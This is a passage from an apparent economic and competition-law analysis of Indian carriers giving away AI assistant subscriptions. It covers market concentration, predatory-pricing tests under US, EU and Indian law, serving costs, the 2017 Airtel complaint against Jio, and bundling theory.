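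Frontier models and assistants have different customers. A software company that needs a model for its own product cannot use a ChatGPT subscription, and a student cannot easily use raw access to a model. OpenAI and Google sell in both markets. Perplexity is an answer engine that searches the web and writes a reply from what it finds. It relies partly on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so those companies still do some of the work when Perplexity wins a user.

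The two markets can move in opposite directions. For example, suppose Perplexity, ChatGPT and Gemini each have a third of assistant users, and Perplexity splits its questions equally among models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Perplexity then grows to 70%, and the other two assistants shrink to 15% each.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants: Perplexity, ChatGPT, Gemini | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 70%, 15%, 15% |
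| HHI for assistants | 3,333 | 5,350 |
| Models: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | 44.4%, 44.4%, 11.1% | 38.3%, 38.3%, 23.3% |
| HHI for models | 4,074 | 3,483 |

The assistant market becomes much more concentrated, while the model market becomes less concentrated because Perplexity buys from several suppliers. If Perplexity bought everything from OpenAI, its growth would concentrate both markets.

A user who moves from ChatGPT to Gemini, by contrast, shifts demand from OpenAI's models to Google's. But the effect on the frontier model market as a whole could be small, because much of the demand comes from businesses. Nolan (2026), in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*, reported survey figures from Menlo Ventures that gave Anthropic about a third of the enterprise market, OpenAI 25% and Google about 20%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so the exact figures deserve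 some caution. Still, a company with few consumer users can be a leading supplier of models, and free subscriptions for Jio customers do not directly affect its business sales.

The geographic market may also differ between layers. Khaleej Times noted that Google and OpenAI made these particular packages free only in India. If companies can set a separate price for Indian consumers, India is in effect a separate market for assistants. Developers buy access to frontier models from much the same few suppliers everywhere, which suggests that market is wider than India. Mobile connections are a third candidate market, and an easier one to define because people pay for them and the standard price test works.

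### Concentration among Indian assistants

The most useful public figures for India come from the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower. TechCrunch's *India's AI boom pushes firms to trade near-term revenue for users* reported the firm's estimates of monthly active users for January 2026, about three months after Jio's offer began.

| Assistant | Monthly users | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
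| ChatGPT | 180 million | 54.7% | 2,993 |
| Gemini | 118 million | 35.9% | 1,286 |
| Perplexity | 19 million | 5.8% | 33 |
| Meta AI | 12 million | 3.6% | 13 |
| Total | 329 million | 100% | about 4,330 |

The HHI of 4,330 is well above 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 US merger guidelines. ChatGPT and Gemini account for almost all of the index, so errors in the two smaller figures would hardly change it.

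Leaving out other assistants, including Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and Copilot, matters more. If one missing assistant had 20 million Indian users, the index would fall to about 3,880. Meta AI's 12 million presumably covers only its separate app and leaves out people who use it inside WhatsApp. Counting them could completely change the measured concentration, though many of them may have opened it once by accident.

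A high index does not show that the carrier deals caused the concentration, and Airtel's deal probably reduced it. If Perplexity had stayed at its mid-2025 level of 3.7 million users, and the other services had their actual January user counts, the January index would have been about 4,720. This comparison is rough because Sensor Tower's estimate of ChatGPT's users rose from 19.8 million to 180 million over the same months. Much of that growth was real, but the firm may also have changed what it counts.

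The effect of Jio's deal is harder to judge from the HHI. Suppose Gemini gained another 62 million users who had never used an assistant, drawing level with ChatGPT. The HHI would fall slightly, to about 4,270, because ChatGPT's share would shrink. Perplexity and Meta AI would also lose share, to 4.9% and 3.1%. The HHI could therefore fall while smaller companies found it harder to stay in the market, so an authority worried about them should look at their user numbers directly.

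### Other snapshots and why they disagree

Other measures give very different results. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, by Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, uses Sensor Tower's worldwide mobile data for December 2025, in which ChatGPT had 78.5% of daily users, Gemini about 12.5% and Claude roughly 0.5%. Revenue was even more lopsided, with ChatGPT earning over $9 million a day through its mobile app. Claude earned 61% more than Gemini with about a twenty-fifth of the users, because its revenue per user was more than 40 times as high. Nolan reported that ChatGPT's share fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, according to another tracker, Apptopia.

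The table compares these figures. Where a source does not divide up the smaller companies' shares, the HHI is a range.

| Measure | ChatGPT or OpenAI | Gemini or Google | Others | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users, India, January 2026 (TechCrunch) | 54.7% | 35.9% | Perplexity 5.8%, Meta AI 3.6% | 4,330 |
| Daily mobile users, worldwide, December 2025 (Cohen and colleagues) | 78.5% | 12.5% | Claude 0.5%, four others 9% | 6,340–6,400 |
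| Mobile revenue of the three leaders, worldwide, December 2025 (calculated from Cohen and colleagues) | 97% | 1% | Claude 2% | 9,400 |
| App share, January 2026 (Nolan) | 45.3% | 25.2% | Grok 15.2%, rest 14.3% | 2,920–3,120 |
| Enterprise models (Nolan) | 25% | 20% | Anthropic 33%, rest 22% | 2,110–2,600 |

The rows count different things, so they can't be read as a trend. Claude does best in rich countries and Gemini in countries where most phones run Android, such as India, so worldwide shares are a poor guide to Indian ones. Mobile figures also leave out people who encounter Gemini inside Google Search. A free Jio subscription adds a user but no revenue, so the deal would barely affect the revenue row.

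The choice between counting daily and monthly users matters most when judging a giveaway. Worldwide, 43.5% of ChatGPT's monthly users opened it on a given day, against 17% for Gemini. Khaleej Times reported that ChatGPT had 73 million daily users in India in the months after the free offers began. If Gemini's worldwide ratio held there, its 118 million monthly users would include about 20 million daily users. Counting only these two companies, the HHI would be about 5,220 by monthly users and 6,620 by daily users. This is only an estimate, but it suggests that many people who have Gemini use it occasionally, and a monthly count gives them the same weight as people who rely on an assistant every day.

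The January figures are also getting old. Both companies have since passed a billion users worldwide, but even those totals are not directly comparable because OpenAI counts weekly users and Google counts monthly users.

A falling share also doesn't mean that a company is losing users. In the data that Cohen and colleagues used, ChatGPT's share of daily users fell from 89% to about 79% between May 2023 and December 2025, while the number of those users more than tripled to 392 million. Across fifteen launches of new models, they found that total daily users grew by an average of 13.7% in the following month, though they warned that publicity and other events could explain part of this growth. In a market that is expanding so quickly, Google could gain tens of millions of Indian users without OpenAI losing many.

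### When people use several assistants

The HHI works best when each customer buys from one seller. The January figures count someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini twice, so the total of 329 million users overstates the number of people. Apptopia found that one in five AI users used more than one app. If that held in India, and each of those people used exactly two, there would be about 274 million people. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* also found that people increasingly use different models and products.

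The HHI can overstate market power when people use more than one assistant (multi-homing). If 100 people all use both ChatGPT and Gemini, each company has half of the total user count, and the HHI is 5,000. It would also be 5,000 if 50 people used only ChatGPT and 50 used only Gemini. But in the first case, anyone unhappy with one assistant can open the other, so each company has to be more careful about making its product worse. Delrahim described multi-homing as a limit on what platforms can do, citing passengers who keep both Uber and Lyft on their phones.

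Counting monthly users can also understate concentration in actual use. Suppose the same 100 people put nine of every ten questions to ChatGPT and one to Gemini. The monthly figures still give an HHI of 5,000, but counting questions gives shares of 90% and 10%, and an HHI of 8,200. A carrier deal could easily create this pattern if millions of people activate a free subscription and then rarely use it.

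An authority would therefore need to know how much the companies' users overlap, as the OECD recommended for markets where firms compete for attention. It could ask a sample of Indian users which assistants they had opened in the past month, how often, and which one they would use if their favourite got slower or showed more advertisements. The last answer matters most, because if most Jio customers with free Gemini would go back to ChatGPT within a day if Gemini got worse, Google has much less power over them than a 36% share suggests.

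## Testing whether the free offer is predatory pricing

An authority testing for predatory pricing first asks whether the company is dominant, because a company with little market power can rarely do lasting damage by selling at a loss. It then compares the price with the cost of supplying the product. Finally, it looks at why the company priced so low and, in some countries, whether the company could earn the losses back later (recoupment). For a free subscription, the cost comparison looks easy, and most of the difficulty is in assessing dominance and motive.

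### American, European and Indian rules

Under the American rule, which the US Supreme Court set out in *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), a complainant must prove both that a price was below cost and that the seller had a good prospect of recouping its losses. The Court reasoned that if prices never rise afterwards, customers have only paid less. In that case, Liggett, a small cigarette maker, accused Brown & Williamson of selling generic cigarettes at a loss to make Liggett raise its prices. The Court accepted that a jury could find the prices had been below cost for about eighteen months. Liggett still lost, because Brown & Williamson had only about 12% of the cigarette market and no realistic way to recoup its losses.

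The European rule dates from a 1991 case about AKZO, a Dutch chemicals company that threatened a small British rival, ECS, and then undercut it. The Court of Justice held that a dominant company abuses its position if it prices below average variable cost, which is the total of the costs that rise and fall with output, divided by the number of units. Since every such sale loses money, the Court saw no reason to price this way except to eliminate a competitor. If the price covers average variable cost but not average total cost, it is abusive only if the authority shows that it was part of a plan to eliminate a competitor.

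The Court's reasoning doesn't fit free trials well, because a company can lose money on a trial and still expect the same customer to pay later. The European Commission still applied the rule to a young, fast-growing market in 2003, when it fined Wanadoo, France Télécom's internet subsidiary, €10.35 million for selling broadband below cost. The Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2009 and confirmed that the Commission did not have to prove recoupment.

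Section 4 of India's Competition Act forbids a dominant company to charge a predatory price, which it defines as a price below cost "with a view to reduce competition or eliminate competitors". The Competition Commission of India (CCI) replaced its regulations on measuring cost in May 2025, two months before Airtel's offer began. During the consultation, one respondent argued that the CCI should also have to consider whether the company could later recoup its losses. The CCI rejected this in its *General Statement* (2025) because the Act does not require it.

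| | United States | European Union | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market position | Monopoly power, or a dangerous probability of gaining it | Dominance | Dominance |
| Price | Below an appropriate measure of cost, often average variable cost | Below average variable cost, or below average total cost as part of a plan | Below average variable cost, unless the CCI gives reasons for another measure |
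| Purpose | Intent to monopolise, if the company has no monopoly yet | Presumed when the price is below average variable cost | To reduce competition or eliminate competitors |
| Recoupment | Required | Not required | Not required |

Predatory pricing by a dominant company is harder to prove under American law than under Indian law. But American law can also apply to a company that is still on its way to a monopoly, while Indian law cannot. This difference matters when a small company gives its product away to become a large one.

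### Which costs count

Under the 2025 regulations, which TaxGuru reproduces in full, the CCI generally uses average variable cost. In specific cases it may use another measure if it gives written reasons. One alternative is average avoidable cost, which counts everything the company would have saved by not producing the extra output.

Average variable cost and average avoidable cost can lead to different conclusions about a giveaway. Suppose a free offer brings an assistant five million extra users. Electricity and usage fees cost ₹15 per user per month, and the company leases more servers for a year at ₹125 million a month. The lease costs the same however many questions people ask, so an accountant might call it fixed and put average variable cost at ₹15. But the company would not have signed the lease without the giveaway, so average avoidable cost also includes the lease's ₹25 per user,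 for a total of ₹40. If advertisers paid ₹20 per user per month, revenue would be above average variable cost but below average avoidable cost. If the company already had enough idle servers, it would not need the lease, and revenue would be above both.

A third option, long-run average incremental cost, also includes the product's fixed and sunk costs, such as the cost of training a model. On that measure, OpenAI would probably be selling below cost almost everywhere. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reported from audited accounts that the company lost about $38.5 billion in 2025. According to TechSpot, research and development cost $19.18 billion, more than OpenAI's revenue for the year, while the cost of revenue, which is roughly the cost of serving customers, was $7.5 billion. If OpenAI's full-price subscriptions failed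 the test too, failing it would not help show whether the free ones are predatory. Average variable or avoidable cost is therefore a better measure for these offers, though it lets a rich company spend heavily on training without that spending counting against its prices.

Some respondents wanted the CCI to keep market value as an alternative benchmark, partly because of businesses that rely on advertising. The CCI refused because market value depends on what people will pay, not on production cost. It said it would assess digital markets case by case. Its statement does not settle whether advertising revenue counts as part of the price, and the answer could decide a case about an AI assistant. Under the logic of two-sided markets, the CCI should add up everything the company receives for serving a user, including payments from advertisers and carriers, and compare the total with the cost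 of serving that user.

### What it costs to answer

Free software is rarely priced below average variable cost, because an extra copy costs almost nothing. But an AI assistant must run a large model for every answer, a process called inference. An extra user usually costs a social network very little, while a new ChatGPT user can set off dozens or hundreds of costly computations a day, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT may be free to use*. A free assistant is therefore priced below average variable cost unless someone else pays.

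Outsiders can estimate the gap only roughly. Sacra, an investment research firm, put OpenAI's inference costs at $8.4 billion in 2025 and projected $14.1 billion for 2026. The newsletter beyond10x, in *The Math Behind Your $20 Subscription of LLM models*, cites Sacra as attributing about 34% of the 2026 figure, or $4.8 billion, to 850 million free users. That comes to $5.65 per free user per year, or about ₹42 a month. The estimate is thinly sourced but plausible, and nobody has published a better figure for free users.

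Subscribers to a paid plan probably cost more, since they get higher limits and stronger models. Sri Muppidi's *OpenAI Is Getting More Efficient at Running Its AI, Internal Financials Show* reports that computing for paying users took about 30% of the revenue they brought in by October 2025, down from about 65% in January 2024. At 30%, computing for a ChatGPT Go subscriber paying ₹399 a month would cost about ₹120. This is probably too high for Go, because the average includes business customers and people on expensive plans who use the most demanding features. Indians also use AI apps somewhat less. The Hans India's *India Emerges as Global Leader in AI App Downloads*, which draws on Sensor Tower data, reports that Americans spend 21% more time per week on them than Indians do.

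The lowest figure is an industry estimate of $2 per user for Perplexity Pro, or about ₹15 a month over a year. A reasonable guess for the cost of an Indian user on one of the free plans is therefore between ₹15 and ₹120 a month. An authority should not rely on any single figure in that range without seeing the company's records.

A regulator would also have to check whether the company books the computing that serves free users as marketing. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) lowered its estimate of OpenAI's sales and marketing spending in a revision that took out this computing. If a company books it as marketing, it may not appear in the cost of revenue. The company might then argue that it is not a cost of production, since the Indian regulations don't list marketing among their examples. That argument is weak, because the computing produces the answers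 whichever budget pays for it.

OpenAI's advertising revenue, which it reported in August 2026 as $1 billion a year, so far covers about a fifth of the projected $4.8 billion cost of serving free users. Carrier payments could cover the full cost of a free offer. If Perplexity spent ₹15 a month on each active subscriber and Airtel paid it ₹20, Perplexity would make a profit even though customers paid nothing, and there would be no predatory price to investigate.

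### How many users would have to pay

The following example is illustrative. A company gives away an assistant for 12 months and then charges ₹399 a month. People who convert, meaning that they start paying, stay for 10 months on average. Serving a user costs the same amount, s, in every month. The company breaks even when the profit from converts equals the cost of the free year:

converts' share × 10 × (399 − s) = 12 × s

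If the monthly serving cost per user, s, is ₹80, each free user costs ₹960 over the year, and each one who later converts to a paid plan brings in ₹3,190 after serving costs. About 30% of free users must then convert for the offer to break even. If s is ₹20, the free year costs ₹240 per user, each convert brings in ₹3,790, and the break-even rate falls to about 6%.

| Serving cost per month | Cost of the free year | Profit per convert | Share who must convert |
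|---|---|---|---|
| ₹15 | ₹180 | ₹3,840 | 5% |
| ₹20 | ₹240 | ₹3,790 | 6% |
| ₹42 | ₹504 | ₹3,570 | 14% |
| ₹80 | ₹960 | ₹3,190 | 30% |
| ₹120 | ₹1,440 | ₹2,790 | 52% |

The required share depends about as much on how long converts stay, and it doubles if they leave after five months instead of ten. Tax has a smaller effect. If the ₹399 price includes India's 18% sales tax, the company keeps ₹338, and the required share at a serving cost of ₹80 rises from 30% to 37%. Ad revenue from people who go back to the free version would lower the required share.

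India accounted for about 20% of the world's generative AI app downloads in 2025 and about 1% of in-app spending, according to The Hans India. *India Saw 16% Of Global GenAI App Downloads In 2025* (Das Gupta, 2026), also citing Sensor Tower, puts the shares at 16% and less than 1%. The two reports may count different apps, but on either set of figures the average download in India brought in roughly a twentieth as much in-app spending as one elsewhere.

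These percentages are not conversion rates, but they allow a rough estimate. One percent of the $5 billion spent in AI apps worldwide is $50 million, or ₹4.5 billion, which would pay for about 940,000 year-long subscriptions at ₹399 a month. ChatGPT alone had an estimated 180 million monthly users in India by January 2026, so by this estimate fewer than one user in a hundred was paying through an app. The true share of paying users is higher because some people pay on the web, and the free offers reduced spending late in the year. ChatGPT's Indian in-app revenue fell by about a third in November, the month Go became free.

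Spending also grew by 240% in 2025, though from a small base, and people who have used a paid plan for a year may be more willing to pay than those who have only tried the free version. Even so, a company that needs 6% of its free users in India to convert is being ambitious, and one that needs 30% almost certainly can't expect to recover its costs from subscriptions at that price.

These figures make a plan to raise prices once rivals have gone look unpromising, although a complainant could cite them as evidence that the company has one. Indians who will not pay ₹399 for an assistant are unlikely to pay ₹800 just because only one is left, so even a monopolist would struggle to recoup its losses from them. Business Standard reported in April 2026 that apps of all kinds earn about $0.03 per download in India, against more than $0.20 in Southeast Asia and Latin America. The low spending fits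 better with other motives, such as future advertising or a larger user count to show investors. The poor prospect of recouping losses would probably end the case under the American rule. Under the Indian rule, it would only make the purpose of eliminating competitors harder to prove.

### Airtel's 2017 complaint against Jio

The CCI has already considered a complaint by one of these carriers about the other's free launch. Jio opened its mobile network on 5 September 2016 and charged nothing for calls or data, first under a "Welcome Offer" until December and then under a "Happy New Year" offer. In February 2017 Airtel, then the largest carrier, accused Jio of predatory pricing and its parent, Reliance Industries, of using its wealth from other businesses to fund the free service.

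Airtel's argument about cost was strong. At the time, carriers paid one another 14 paise a minute for calls that ended on another network. A Jio customer who made ten minutes of such calls a day paid Jio nothing but cost it ₹42 a month in these fees alone. Airtel added that no other carrier had offered anything similar, so Jio could not say that it was only matching a competitor.

To show that Jio was dominant, Airtel asked the CCI to look only at 4G services. MediaNama's *Here's why CCI dismissed Airtel's complaint against Jio* (2017) lists the evidence. Jio had over 72 million 4G users, the largest wireless broadband base in India, as well as 66% of all 4G base stations and half of the radio spectrum in one of the main 4G bands.

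The CCI dismissed the complaint on 9 June 2017. It defined the market as all wireless telecom services, because 4G phones also work on 3G networks and the two services cost customers about the same. It also expected any new carrier to start with the latest technology. In that wider market Airtel had 23.5% of subscribers, Vodafone 18.1%, Idea 16.9% and Jio 6.4%. Bar and Bench notes that Jio was behind six other carriers and had less than 7% in each of India's 22 telecom regions. The government capped how much spectrum any carrier could hold, and customers could change carrier and keep their number.

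Because Jio was not dominant, the case did not depend on the cost of its calls. The CCI closed it without ordering an investigation, so nobody established whether Jio's prices were below average variable cost. Libertatem Magazine quotes the CCI as writing that "providing free services cannot by itself raise competition concerns" unless a dominant company does so in order to exclude competitors. Airtel had not shown that any competitor had left the market or that Jio intended to drive any out. The CCI saw the offers as a short-term way for a newcomer to attract customers from established companies. It also rejected the argument about Reliance's investment in Jio, because treating such investment as anticompetitive would discourage companies from entering markets.

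Later events make the decision look worse, at least at first. In November 2017 Business Standard reported that Reliance Communications was closing its 2G and 3G business after its merger with the carrier Aircel fell through, and that Airtel was buying the Tata group's mobile business. The newspaper said this consolidation was widely seen as a result of Jio's prices. Vodafone and Idea merged in 2018. Jio went from seventh place to first, and India now has three large private carriers and a state-owned one. The private carriers raised their prices in 2019, 2021 and 2024.

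Critics of the decision can say that the CCI measured Jio's power when it was bound to look small. By the time Jio was large enough to be dominant, it had ended the free offer and was charging customers, so there was no longer a predatory price to examine. Bhatia and Palepu anticipated this difficulty in a commentary on Jio's launch for the *Economic and Political Weekly*, arguing that the pricing might not count as predatory "even if its behaviour certainly is".

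Defenders of Jio's free launch can answer that it gave tens of millions of people mobile data and forced established carriers to compete. Several of the companies that left were already weak and heavily in debt. Airtel survived, and the price rises do not prove recoupment, because Jio also had to pay for building a national network. Customers still have some power. Ghosh (2026), in *Airtel Loses 24 Lakh Active Users In 30 Days*, reported that Airtel lost 2.4 million active users in October 2026 after withdrawing several cheap plans. But its share of active users fell by only 0.2 percentage points, a small penalty for removing the options that poorer customers relied on.

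The critics are right about the gap in the law, but the Jio case is weaker evidence that the CCI should have stopped the free offer, because a ban might have left India with the same established carriers and more expensive data.

Two years later, the Supreme Court of India (2019) took a broader view of dominance when it refused to stop an investigation into Uber. A rival taxi company, Meru, had alleged that Uber was losing ₹204 on every trip. The Court reasoned that losses on this scale would affect competitors in Uber's favour, which is part of the Act's definition of dominance. On that reading, the ability to keep losing money can be evidence of market power, a view that the CCI had rejected when Airtel complained about Reliance. But the judgment only allowed the investigation to continue, and the CCI closed the case in 2021 after finding that strong competition from Ola kept Uber from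 being dominant.

### Perplexity, OpenAI and Google

Perplexity's position is close to Jio's in 2017. It had 5.8% of monthly assistant users in India in January 2026, even after six months of the Airtel offer, and its main competitors were much larger and richer. The CCI would almost certainly find that it was not dominant. A complainant might propose a narrower market of AI search services, as Airtel proposed a separate 4G market, but ChatGPT and Gemini also search the web and the CCI would probably include them. Perplexity may well have sold below average variable cost, because it pays other companies for some of its models and may have received nothing from Airtel. Under Indian and European law, that would not matter unless Perplexity were dominant. An American complainant would have to show a dangerous probability that Perplexity could monopolise the market and recoup its losses, and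 could not plausibly do so while Google and OpenAI remain in the market.

OpenAI comes closest to dominance. ChatGPT had 54.7% of monthly users in India and, according to The Hans India, more than 60% of in-app revenue from generative AI. European courts presume dominance at 50% unless there are exceptional circumstances. India has no such threshold, and section 19(4) of its Act requires the CCI to consider other factors, including the size of competitors and how dependent customers are. OpenAI could cite Gemini's rapid growth and Business Today's *ChatGPT’s dominance is fading* (2026), which reported in June that ChatGPT's worldwide share had fallen below 50%, though a market limited to India would require Indian figures.

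The price of ChatGPT Go was probably below average variable cost for most of the free year, when neither advertisers nor a carrier was paying towards it. But the avoidable cost of the offer is lower than the full cost of serving Go users, because many of them were already using ChatGPT for free. If a Go user costs ₹80 a month and a free user ₹42, upgrading a free user to Go costs OpenAI only ₹38 more a month. Using ₹38 in the break-even example lowers the share of users who would have to convert from 30% to about 13%.

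OpenAI also has a good defence on the question of purpose. Section 4 makes an exception for prices that a company adopts to meet competition, and OpenAI can use it because Airtel and Jio were already giving away rival assistants when Go became free. Airtel had argued in 2017 that Jio could not use this defence because nobody else was offering free service. A complainant would need documents showing that OpenAI meant to do more than keep its own users, such as a plan to extend the offer until Perplexity ran out of money.

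Google is the hardest of the three to judge. Gemini had 35.9% of monthly users in India, which alone would probably not make Google dominant in assistants. But the Act also counts a company's resources, and Google could afford the giveaway for far longer than Perplexity. The Uber judgment would help a complainant get an investigation started on those grounds, but the Jio order would help Google because it refused to treat a rich parent company as a source of dominance.

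If Google AI Pro costs ₹80 a month per user to provide, and customers who subscribe after the eighteen free months pay ₹1,950 a month for ten months, Google breaks even when about 8% subscribe. Few Jio customers are likely to pay that much. If Google had to cut the price to ₹399 to keep them, 45% would have to subscribe for it to break even. Unless Google believes that 8% will pay full price, it probably expects to recover the cost from something other than these subscriptions.

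One possible reason for Google to offer Gemini free is to protect its search advertising. That motive would fit the American rule poorly, because the rule concerns recoupment through later prices above the competitive level, and Google would be keeping profits it already earns in another market. Under the Indian rule, the CCI could set recoupment aside and ask whether Google meant to weaken competitors. A Google document that valued the Jio offer by the number of searches it kept from going to ChatGPT would be evidence of a commercial motive, but not an unlawful one. The CCI would need something closer to the threats in AKZO, such as a plan to keep Gemini free until a particular competitor left the Indian market.

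## Testing whether bundling or exclusivity shuts rivals out

A free subscription can pass every test for predatory pricing and still harm competition through foreclosure. Any successful product takes customers from its rivals, so an authority has to show that the deal, rather than a better product, took so many customers from rivals that they became weaker competitors.

A carrier deal could shut out rivals through bundling, if people who get one assistant with their phone plan stop considering others. It could also shut them out through exclusivity, if the contract bars the carrier from promoting other assistants or the AI company from working with other carriers.

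### The Chicago objection and Whinston's reply

Chicago school economists argued that a monopolist gains nothing by forcing a second product on its customers. In a simple example, a country has one carrier, which also owns an AI assistant, and none of the products costs anything to supply. Each customer values the phone plan at ₹349 a month, the carrier's assistant at ₹50 and a rival's better assistant at ₹80.

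If the carrier sells the products separately, it charges ₹349 for the plan. Competition pushes the price of its weaker assistant to zero, the rival charges ₹30, and customers choose the rival. The carrier earns ₹349 per customer.

If the carrier sells the plan only together with its own assistant, people must choose between the bundle and the rival's assistant. The rival cuts its price to zero, so its customers get ₹80 of value for free. To match that, the carrier can charge at most 349 + 50 − 80 = ₹319. It wins every customer but earns ₹30 less per customer, because it has to compensate them for giving up the better assistant. *Tying with Network Effects* (Choi, Jeon and Whinston, 2025) quotes the textbook conclusion that a seller "cannot get two monopoly profits from one monopoly."

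The best-known reply is Whinston (1989), published in the *American Economic Review* in 1990. *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* shows that tying can be profitable if it changes which firms remain in the market for the second product. A carrier that has committed itself to the bundle loses its profit on the plan whenever a customer refuses, so it prices the bundle very low and takes sales from the rival assistant. Suppose the rival earns ₹40 a month per customer and has fixed costs of ₹400 million a month. It needs 10 million customers to break even, and if the bundle leaves it with 8 million, it closes. The carrier can then charge more for its own assistant.

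Choi and colleagues point out that Whinston's main model works only if the rival leaves the market and the monopolist can commit to the bundle, for example by building the two products together. The Indian deals don't fit these conditions well. Jio replaced Google AI Pro with Canva after about a year, which suggests little commitment to the bundle. OpenAI sells worldwide, so losing some Jio customers would not make it close. An Indian start-up with few customers abroad is more vulnerable, so an authority worried about exit should look at such start-ups first.

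### When the price cannot fall below zero

Choi and Jeon (2019), in *A Leverage Theory of Tying in Two-Sided Markets with Non-Negative Price Constraints*, found a reason for a company to tie its products that does not depend on committing to the tie. It applies when each user brings in extra revenue, such as from advertisers, but companies can't pay people to use the product.

Suppose each assistant user in the earlier example brings in ₹100 a month from advertisers. When the carrier sells its assistant separately, the price is already zero and cannot go lower. The rival still charges ₹30, so with the advertising money it earns ₹130 a month from each user. Price competition cannot reduce those earnings, so the carrier can gain by capturing the rival's customers.

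The bundle lets the carrier do this by charging ₹319, as before, which amounts to a price of minus ₹30 for the assistant. The rival can't respond by paying customers, so its price can't go below zero. The carrier now earns 319 + 100 = ₹419, ₹70 more than without the bundle. In general, the tie is profitable when the extra revenue per user (₹100) exceeds the rival's quality advantage (₹30).

| Per customer per month | Separate sale | Bundle, rival stops at zero | Bundle, rival can pay users |
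|---|---|---|---|
| Price of plan or bundle | ₹349 | ₹319 | ₹219 |
| Price of rival's assistant | ₹30 | ₹0 | −₹100 |
| Carrier's advertising revenue | ₹0 | ₹100 | ₹100 |
| Carrier's profit | ₹349 | ₹419 | ₹319 |
| Rival's profit | ₹130 | ₹0 | ₹0 |

In the last column, the rival would pay customers up to ₹100, so the carrier would have to cut the bundle to ₹219, and the Chicago result would hold again.

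At first, the tie raises customers' benefit after paying from ₹50 to ₹80, but it lowers the total value created by ₹30 because everyone uses the weaker assistant. Choi and Jeon warn that the customers' gain comes from assuming that all customers are alike. The tie does not make the rival's product cheaper if it was already free, as the basic version of ChatGPT is.

The assumption that companies cannot pay users is realistic for AI assistants, because advertisers gain nothing from someone who opens a chatbot only to be paid. Credit card companies, by contrast, can pay cashback because every purchase earns them a fee.

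Other assumptions are harder to defend in India. The carrier in the model is a monopolist, but a Jio customer who dislikes the bundle can move to Airtel. Choi and Jeon's result also requires that the rival have no bundle of its own, but Perplexity had Airtel before Google had Jio. In the example, the carrier gives up ₹30 on the plan and the assistant's owner gains ₹100. Because Jio and Google are separate companies, Google would have to pay Jio at least ₹30 to make the tie worthwhile for both.

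The tie is even less profitable if some customers multi-home, meaning they take the bundle and also use the rival's assistant. The carrier still gives everyone the ₹30 discount but earns advertising revenue only from customers who don't add the rival, so its gain is ₹100 × (share who don't add the rival) − ₹30. If one in five customers add the rival, the share Apptopia found using more than one app, the gain is still ₹50. It falls to zero when 70% add the rival. The share in India could be well above one in five, because many Jio customers were probably using ChatGPT before they claimed Gemini.

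The extra revenue can also come from customers who find it costly to leave, which matters because Gemini has no advertisers yet. Choi and Jeon obtain a similar result in that case. Suppose switching assistants costs a user ₹70 and there is no advertising. The bundle earns ₹319 in the first period and up to 349 − 30 + 70 = ₹389 in the second, for a total of up to ₹708. Selling the plan alone earns ₹698 over the two periods. With a switching cost below ₹60, the bundle would earn less than selling the plan alone.

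Choi, Jeon and Whinston's newer theory doesn't require the firm to commit to bundling or the rival to exit, but it does require that a product become more useful as more people use it. They apply it to Microsoft's bundling of Teams with Office. Someone who uses an AI assistant alone gains little when a friend uses it too, so the theory fits workplace software better than a free Gemini plan.

### Why the discount-attribution test fails here

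Many bundles offer a discount and leave customers free to buy the products separately. In *Cascade Health Solutions v. PeaceHealth* (2008), an American appeals court adopted a cost test for such bundles, usually called discount attribution. The assessor assigns the whole discount to the product that rivals also sell, then checks whether the remaining price covers the cost of supplying it.

*Assessing the Nine Anticompetitive Practices Under the Draft Digital Competition Bill* (Bhandari, 2025), which Google India and Amazon partly funded, gives the example of a firm that sells two products at ₹100 each or both for ₹150. Taking the whole ₹50 discount off the contested product leaves a price of ₹50. A rival that sells only that product cannot match the offer if its cost of making the product is ₹60, but can if its cost is ₹40. Bhandari uses the rival's cost, but the court used the bundling firm's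 own average variable cost, which tests whether an equally efficient rival could compete.

Jio's ₹349 plan and the ₹1,950 Gemini subscription cost ₹2,299 separately, but the customer pays ₹349 for both. Subtracting the ₹1,950 discount from Gemini's price leaves zero, so the offer fails the test whether Gemini costs ₹15 or ₹120 a month to supply. Any free extra that costs something to supply would also fail, including Jio's Canva offer, so the test cannot separate harmful bundles from harmless ones.

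The result also depends on whose cost the assessor uses. Jio sells the bundle, and if it pays Google nothing, its own cost for the subscription is close to zero and the offer passes. Rivals face the same free product whichever cost is used. The incremental price also isn't zero for everyone. Someone who moved up from an otherwise identical ₹299 plan to get Gemini in effect paid ₹50 for it, which would cover a serving cost of ₹42 but not one of ₹80.

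Schwartz and Vincent (2008), in *Quantity “Forcing” and Exclusion*, explain that bundled discounts can profitably exclude rivals when there are large economies of scale and buyers cannot coordinate. Jio's customers can't coordinate, and they are unlikely to refuse a free subscription to keep a rival in business. An authority should therefore focus on scale, by determining how many Indian users a rival needs to cover its fixed costs and whether Jio's deal leaves the rival with fewer.

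### How much of the market the carriers hold

In *Sonam Sharma v. Apple*, which Bhandari summarises, the CCI looked for two separate products, enough market power in the tying product, and an effect on a "not insubstantial" amount of commerce. A phone plan and an assistant are plainly separate products, and millions of subscriptions are enough commerce, but market power is harder to show.

*Airtel Beats Jio in Mobile Subscriber Additions in October 2026* (Baburajan, 2026) reports TRAI's subscriber figures for that month, the latest available. They include 149 million SIM cards in machines such as meters and vehicles, where an AI assistant would not be used. Airtel supplies 61% of those, so excluding them lowers its count by about 91 million.

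| Carrier | All mobile connections | Without machine SIMs (calculated) | Broadband, fixed and mobile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jio | 39.3% | 41.9% | 48.8% |
| Airtel | 38.1% | 35.1% | 35.1% |
| Vodafone Idea | 15.4% | 15.2% | 11.8% |
| BSNL (state-owned) | 7.3% | 7.8% | 2.6% |
| HHI | 3,280 | 3,280 | 3,770 |

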